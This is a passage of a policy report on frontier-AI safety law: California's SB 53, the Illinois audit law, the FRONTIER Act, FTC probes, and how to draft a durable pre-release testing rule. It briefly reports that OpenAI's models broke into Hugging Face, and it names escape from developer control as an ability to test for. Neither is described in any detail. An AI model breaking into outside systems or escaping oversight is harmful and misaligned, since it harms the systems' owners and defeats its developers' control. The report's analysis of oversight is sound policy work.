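California decided that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report its models' break-in at Hugging Face, but officials investigated anyway. On 3 August a coalition of 15 states demanded an explanation from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Alabama issued a subpoena later that month (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). California opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on 29 September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

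California also had other legal tools. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he was watching whether AI companies obeyed state laws, including those on consumer protection, data security and privacy, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a POLITICO story. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it also signed a binding agreement with him that included security commitments and an internal committee to review the safety of each model.

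That August, OpenAI said it would develop models more slowly while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*. This is a larger change than any that anyone has traced to SB 53. The states' pressure may have contributed, but OpenAI also had strong reasons of its own, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public and had just suffered an embarrassing security failure.

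The FTC has opened another investigation under general law. It confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models. The FTC has not announced any finding against either company.

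The FTC's power comes from a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the agency's 1983 policy on deception, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. The ban applies even if no law required the company to make the claim. Facebook, for example, settled charges in 2011 that it had broken its privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order.

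A safety promise could become enforceable in the same way. If a developer tells hospitals that outside experts test every model before release, then skips the tests for one model, a hospital that relied on the promise would have a plausible complaint. The complaint would be weaker if the promise were a technical threshold deep inside a safety plan, because the FTC would have to show that the threshold mattered to customers. The agency usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, only for breaking a later order. A company can also reduce its exposure by promising less, as it can under SB 53.

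### Can weak duties prepare the way for stronger ones?

Supporters of SB 53 accept that it is modest and value it partly as a basis for later regulation. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) argues that lawmakers risk entrenching rules that do not work if they act too early, and leaving people exposed to serious harm if they wait. A disclosure law gives officials evidence for later rules and practice in checking what companies tell them.

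There are signs of this in California. One of the writers of *Trust but Verify* has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Bonta told Reuters in February that he was building a programme to hold AI companies accountable (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). He also planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" (Hirst and Hossain, *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*), who can also work on cases outside SB 53. But *Trust but Verify* is not a detached source, since another of its writers has moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI.

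The best support for the argument comes from Illinois, where audits will check whether developers followed the kind of safety plan that California required first. Expectations have also risen among companies. *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the state on 22 August to add monitoring during training and evaluation.

Elsewhere, weak duties have stayed weak or become weaker. The EU loosened its staff literacy duty, which no authority could enforce, after almost 18 months. The US health department abolished model cards for hospital software after nearly two years. More than two years after enforcement began, New York City's department mostly waited for complaints and was still missing most of the potential violations that state auditors could find. California, by contrast, has assigned one office to receive reports and is adding staff in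 another. These few cases cannot prove it, but a weak duty may need officials with continuing responsibility for it before it can lead to anything stronger.

A modest law could also reduce the pressure to pass a better one, but California's compromise, SB 53, did not stop Illinois from going further a year later. Senator Wiener now regrets that California did not accept SB 1047, his stronger original bill. The governor had vetoed that bill, though, so the realistic alternative to SB 53 in 2025 was probably no law.

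SB 53 also requires the state to revisit the law every year, as The Next Web notes, which gives both supporters and opponents a regular chance to seek changes. California's legislators will have their first full opportunity to act on OpenAI's request in 2027.

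## How should an AI safety rule be written if it is to last?

A legislature determined to repeal a rule can do so however the rule is written, but several AI duties were removed or delayed with much less effort. The US health department withdrew its own model card rule, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order without needing Congress, and the EU postponed its high-risk duties because the supporting standards were late. A drafter can make a rule harder to withdraw, revoke or postpone in these ways, though this usually means asking companies for less.

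One possible safety rule would require large frontier developers to have their models tested for dangerous abilities before release. No American state yet requires such testing by outsiders. The two drafts of the rule below and the analysis of how they would fare are this report's own.

A fragile version:

> Once the Department has adopted testing standards, no developer may release a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless an accredited laboratory has tested it under those standards and certified that it poses no unreasonable risk. The Department alone enforces this section. It may raise the threshold or exempt any class of model.

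A sturdier version:

> 1. From 1 January 2028, before releasing a new frontier model, a large frontier developer must have a competent, independent tester check it for the ability to help make a biological or chemical weapon, carry out a serious cyberattack, or escape its developer's control.
> 2. Until the Office sets testing methods, the tester chooses its own and describes them in its report.
> 3. Before release, the developer must publish a summary of the results and send the full report to the attorney general, who may sue over any breach of this law.
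> 4. The Office may add developers, models or abilities by rule, but only the legislature may remove them.
> 5. State agencies may buy frontier models only from developers that meet section 1.
> 6. If a court strikes down one section, the others stay in force.

The draft less likely to last would keep a dangerous model off the market, whereas the one more likely to last would let a developer release a model that had done badly on every test, as long as the developer published a summary disclosing those results.

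### Which companies to cover

A threshold based on computing power is easy to apply, because a developer knows before release how many operations it has used. But the threshold can go out of date. Critics of California's SB 1047 feared that its threshold would come to cover routine models while missing smaller ones trained more efficiently, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Suppose a rule covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a developer needs 1.5 × 10^26 to build one that can help design a pathogen. If better methods halve that figure, the next model with the same ability needs only 0.75 × 10^26, and the rule does not cover it.

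Revenue thresholds keep small companies from objecting to a rule by exempting them, but they are also easy to bargain over. To meet opponents' concerns about SB 53, legislators raised its revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, among other changes (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025).

A revenue threshold can miss a rich company that has not yet sold anything. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, finds this loophole in the FRONTIER Act. The act's strictest duties apply only to developers with both high revenue and high spending, so a research venture with little revenue could spend well over $10 billion and avoid them. He would apply them to any developer that meets either condition.

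King would also cover any model that scores high enough on official benchmarks of dangerous abilities, however little computing power went into it. Those scores are closer than computing power to what legislators are worried about. But someone has to run the benchmarks on a great many models to find out which ones the law covers, and a developer that would rather not be covered has little reason to test its models thoroughly.

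The more durable draft uses the definition that California, New York and Illinois already share, and lets the Office add developers not covered by that definition. The drawback is that King's research venture remains exempt until the Office acts.

### When the duty starts

A drafter can choose one fixed date, several staged dates, or a date that depends on another event. Illinois chose staged dates. According to Latham & Watkins, large developers must register with the state from January 2027, but their safety plans and audits are not due until January 2028, and a company that grows into the category later gets 90 days before the audit duty applies. The state also charges these developers fees to cover its costs. By the time the hardest duty begins, officials should have a list of companies and some money to supervise them.

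Introducing a rule in stages lets opponents try to remove each later stage before it begins. The high-risk duties in the EU's AI Act were the last major part due to apply and the main part that lawmakers postponed.

The fragile draft's start date depends on the Department adopting standards, and giving the Department a deadline would help only a little. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days for each of three sets of rules, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, covering the minimum content of safety plans, the licensing of verifiers, and which changes to a model or plan are big enough to trigger new duties. But officials and standards bodies in both the EU and the US have missed such deadlines, so a statute needs to specify what companies must do if the officials are late. Section 2 of the sturdier draft is meant to do this.

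### How much detail to put in the statute

Vague wording makes a statute more likely to be revised. When Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act, she complained that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Legislators replaced the text three months later. The phrase "no unreasonable risk" in the fragile draft is open to the same complaint.

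Technical detail in a statute goes out of date, and only a new vote can correct it. The statute could reasonably set who must test, which abilities they must test for, by when, and who sees the results, and leave the testing methods to an agency. A later official could then replace the tests but not abolish the duty to test.

That official could still choose very easy tests. The June draft of the House bill would have authorised the Secretary of Commerce to set minimum quality standards, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. A secretary who disliked the law could set the minimum close to zero. Legislators can also take such powers away. The AI Omnibus removed the Commission's power to impose a standard plan for monitoring high-risk systems after sale and asked for a voluntary template instead. Naming the three abilities in the statute gives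 some protection, because a court could find that a test unable to detect them doesn't comply.

### Separate parts and shared wording

The fragile draft's requirements depend on one another. Accredited testing requires standards, the certificate requires testing, and the whole draft fails if a court finds "unreasonable risk" too vague. The sturdier draft's sections mostly work independently. If a company persuaded a court that publishing a summary violated its free speech rights, the test would still have to take place and the attorney general would still receive the report.

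Obligations in separate sections are also easier to remove one at a time. California's legislators removed audits from SB 53 and left the safety plans alone, and New York's did much the same. SB 1047 kept its strongest parts, but the governor vetoed the whole bill. Separate sections are the better choice for a legislature that would rather have part of a law than none.

A state AI law is easier to comply with when it copies other states' wording. Latham & Watkins expects companies that already comply in California and New York to need only modest adjustments for most of the Illinois law. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI calls this route to a national standard "reverse federalism". *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds an emerging consensus on published safety plans that extends to bills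 in Michigan and Massachusetts.

A state that copies another state's law also copies its gaps, such as the failure to cover stolen model weights that have not yet hurt anyone. Shared wording also makes it easier for one federal law to override all the state laws at once. A rule is therefore more likely to last if it uses the states' definitions, which companies already know, and changes their texts only to add the test.

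### Federal override and enforcement

A federal drafter, unlike a state, can decide whether federal law will override state law. The three main options are a ceiling that displaces state duties, a ceiling that expires, and a floor that lets stricter state laws stand.

A floor is the most durable arrangement for the public, because opponents would have to defeat several laws instead of one. But it gives companies less reason to support the federal bill, since they would still face different state rules. A broad ceiling can turn state legislators against the bill. King reports that more than 200 of them, from 42 states, signed a letter against the override in the June draft. According to Capitol Releases, the sponsors narrowed the override after seven weeks of feedback, and this changed some minds. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI had called the draft "net-negative as written",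 but called the July bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

In November, Trahan switched to a federal floor, which states could exceed, though she has published only a summary and promised the bill's text later (Targeted News Service). If negotiations return to a ceiling, which would override stricter state laws, legislators could make the override apply only while the matching federal duty is in force. States would then regain their powers if a later administration suspended the duty or a court struck it down.

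Who enforces a rule matters for similar reasons. Only the state attorney general can enforce the Illinois law. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the US attorney general and any state attorney general who opts in could sue, so a change of president would not end enforcement. The bill would also allow penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, so a developer that left an untested model on the market for 100 days could owe up to $100 million. Illinois allows at most $1 million for a first violation.

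A rule draws more opposition when more parties can enforce it, especially if private citizens can sue. Protecting employees who report violations strengthens enforcement with less opposition. Enforcers need these reports because outsiders can rarely tell that a company has skipped a test. New York's final law leaves out such protections, according to MultiState. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the FRONTIER Act gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

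### Ways to keep a rule current

Legislators use several devices to stop a rule from going out of date, and each can also weaken it.

| Device | Example | How it can weaken a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly review of definitions | California's SB 53 | Legislators ignore advice to tighten the rule, or use the occasion to loosen it |
| Delegated power | The Commission's power to limit AI Act duties for products | Officials exempt companies without a full legislative vote |
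| Review clause | The AI Act's review of its prohibitions | An amending bill lets legislators reopen unrelated duties |
| Sunset | Utah's AI disclosure act | The duty ends if legislators do nothing |

California's technology department must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions in SB 53 (California Legislature), but only legislators can adopt its recommendations (Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*). An earlier draft let the attorney general change the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but legislators removed that power in the same round of concessions that removed the audits. The vetoed SB 1047 would have gone further by having an agency update the definition of a covered model every year (California Legislature's *SB 1047*).

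The June draft in the House combined the two approaches. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it would have had the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation recommend changes to the definitions every year from 2028, and it would have allowed the Secretary of Commerce to write rules to carry out the law.

The EU delegates some changes to the Commission and lets legislators stop them. The AI Omnibus gives the Commission a new power to limit duties for products. The power lasts five years and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects, and either institution can revoke it at any time. Each measure takes effect only if neither institution objects within three months, and either can extend that deadline by another three months. Congress could not copy this exactly, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can overturn an agency's decision only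 by passing a law.

Whether officials can extend or narrow a rule matters as much as who controls those officials. This European power and the FRONTIER Act's power to raise its thresholds can only narrow duties. King thinks officials should at least be able to move the computing threshold both ways. Unlike the bill, the sturdier draft lets the Office extend the duty but not shrink it. That could keep harmless models under the law for years, and if enough companies complain about pointless tests, legislators may cut useful ones too.

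Review clauses can lead to stronger rules. In explaining its ban on nudification tools, the European Union cites the AI Act's requirement to keep its prohibitions under review. The FRONTIER Act would have Congress's auditors report every year on the market for verifiers and their independence from the AI industry. A finding that there are too few verifiers could lead to more funding for them, or give companies an argument for postponing the verification duty.

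A sunset clause favours whoever gains if legislators do nothing. Utah's disclosure act would have expired without an extension. The June draft instead put the time limit on its override of state law, so inaction would have returned power to the states. To make a duty last, a drafter should therefore put expiry dates on its exemptions but not on the duty itself.

### The two drafts under pressure

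Suppose first that the testing standards are two years late. The fragile draft has no effect during that time, and companies that dislike it have a reason to prolong the work on standards. The sturdier draft takes effect on time, with testers using their own methods. Early results would be hard to compare, and some testers would be too lenient. A shortage of testers would be worse, because a developer waiting months for an appointment would have a good case for delay. The legislature could let a developer's own staff test a model they did not build when no outside tester is available, but developers would then have an incentive to claim that none was available.

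Next, a new governor opposes the law and appoints a department head who agrees. Under the fragile draft, that official can exempt every current model by rule, or not enforce the ban, without a vote by the legislature. Under the sturdier draft, the Office can set weak testing methods but cannot exempt a model. In many states voters also elect the attorney general separately from the governor, though an attorney general may be just as reluctant to sue. It would help to copy the Illinois rule that a developer must keep its full audit report for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterwards, so that a later attorney general could find out what the tests had shown.

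A state rule is much less likely to survive a preemption bill. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would probably override the central test in both drafts, because that test is a form of outside verification. Careful definitions and a clause on separate sections don't help when Congress has chosen to reserve the subject for federal law. Section 5 might survive, because the bill preserves state rules on procurement. But that section would apply only to developers that want to sell to state agencies, and a company could decide that the contracts are not worth the trouble. Under the floor that Trahan proposed in November, the whole sturdier draft would have a fair chance of surviving, provided whoever compares the laws judges it to be stronger than the federal one.

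The sturdier draft thus holds up well against late standards, moderately well against a hostile governor, and badly against Congress, but it gives no one the power to stop a release. If a test found that a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, the developer could publish a summary and release the model the next day. Other laws might make the company hesitate, since the published result would be strong evidence against it in a negligence case. But if lawmakers think such a model is likely within a year or two, a ban may be worth more than a disclosure rule even if it is less likely to last, and they should at least give an official the power to suspend a release.

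### Should a rule last when the technology changes within months?

Some writers doubt that AI rules should be written to last. King argues that today's technical criteria will become "at best quantitatively misguided and at worst non-applicable". He thinks even the model may stop being the right thing to regulate, because controls on it can miss what customers do when they adapt it. He would leave technical judgments like these to the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers. The idea draws on a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark, in which the government sets the goals and private regulators compete to meet them.

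In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey supports mandated transparency as a starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. Governor Newsom had made a similar point when he vetoed SB 1047, writing that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself" (quoted by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee). Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also warn against entrenching a rule that does not work. That danger is the best argument for a sunset clause, which forces legislators to look at the evidence before they renew a duty.

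Patashnik's research suggests that laws last when people make investments that depend on them. A testing firm is unlikely to hire biologists for a duty that may expire in two years, so a temporary rule can fail for lack of testers. Obernolte and Trahan, the House sponsors, say AI policy can be "built to last" only if both parties write it.

Commercial pressure is another reason to bind developers. When Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic's California plan as weak, Dario Amodei answered that the company needed flexibility, and a developer does need to change its tests as models improve. But a developer may most want flexibility just after a rival has released a better model, when it is most important to the public that the developer keep its promise.

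King's position is closer to the case for binding rules than it first appears. The bill he supports would impose permanent duties, with large fines, and leave the details to people who can update them. Both sides could accept a permanent duty to test models, with tests that change over time. They would still disagree about how easily officials should be able to loosen that duty. For companies with more than $500 million in revenue, an unnecessary test is a small burden compared with the harm of releasing a dangerous model unchecked, so the duty should be hard to loosen. This argument is weaker for rules that cover small firms or ban a product, and an expiry date may be a reasonable concession to get such rules passed.
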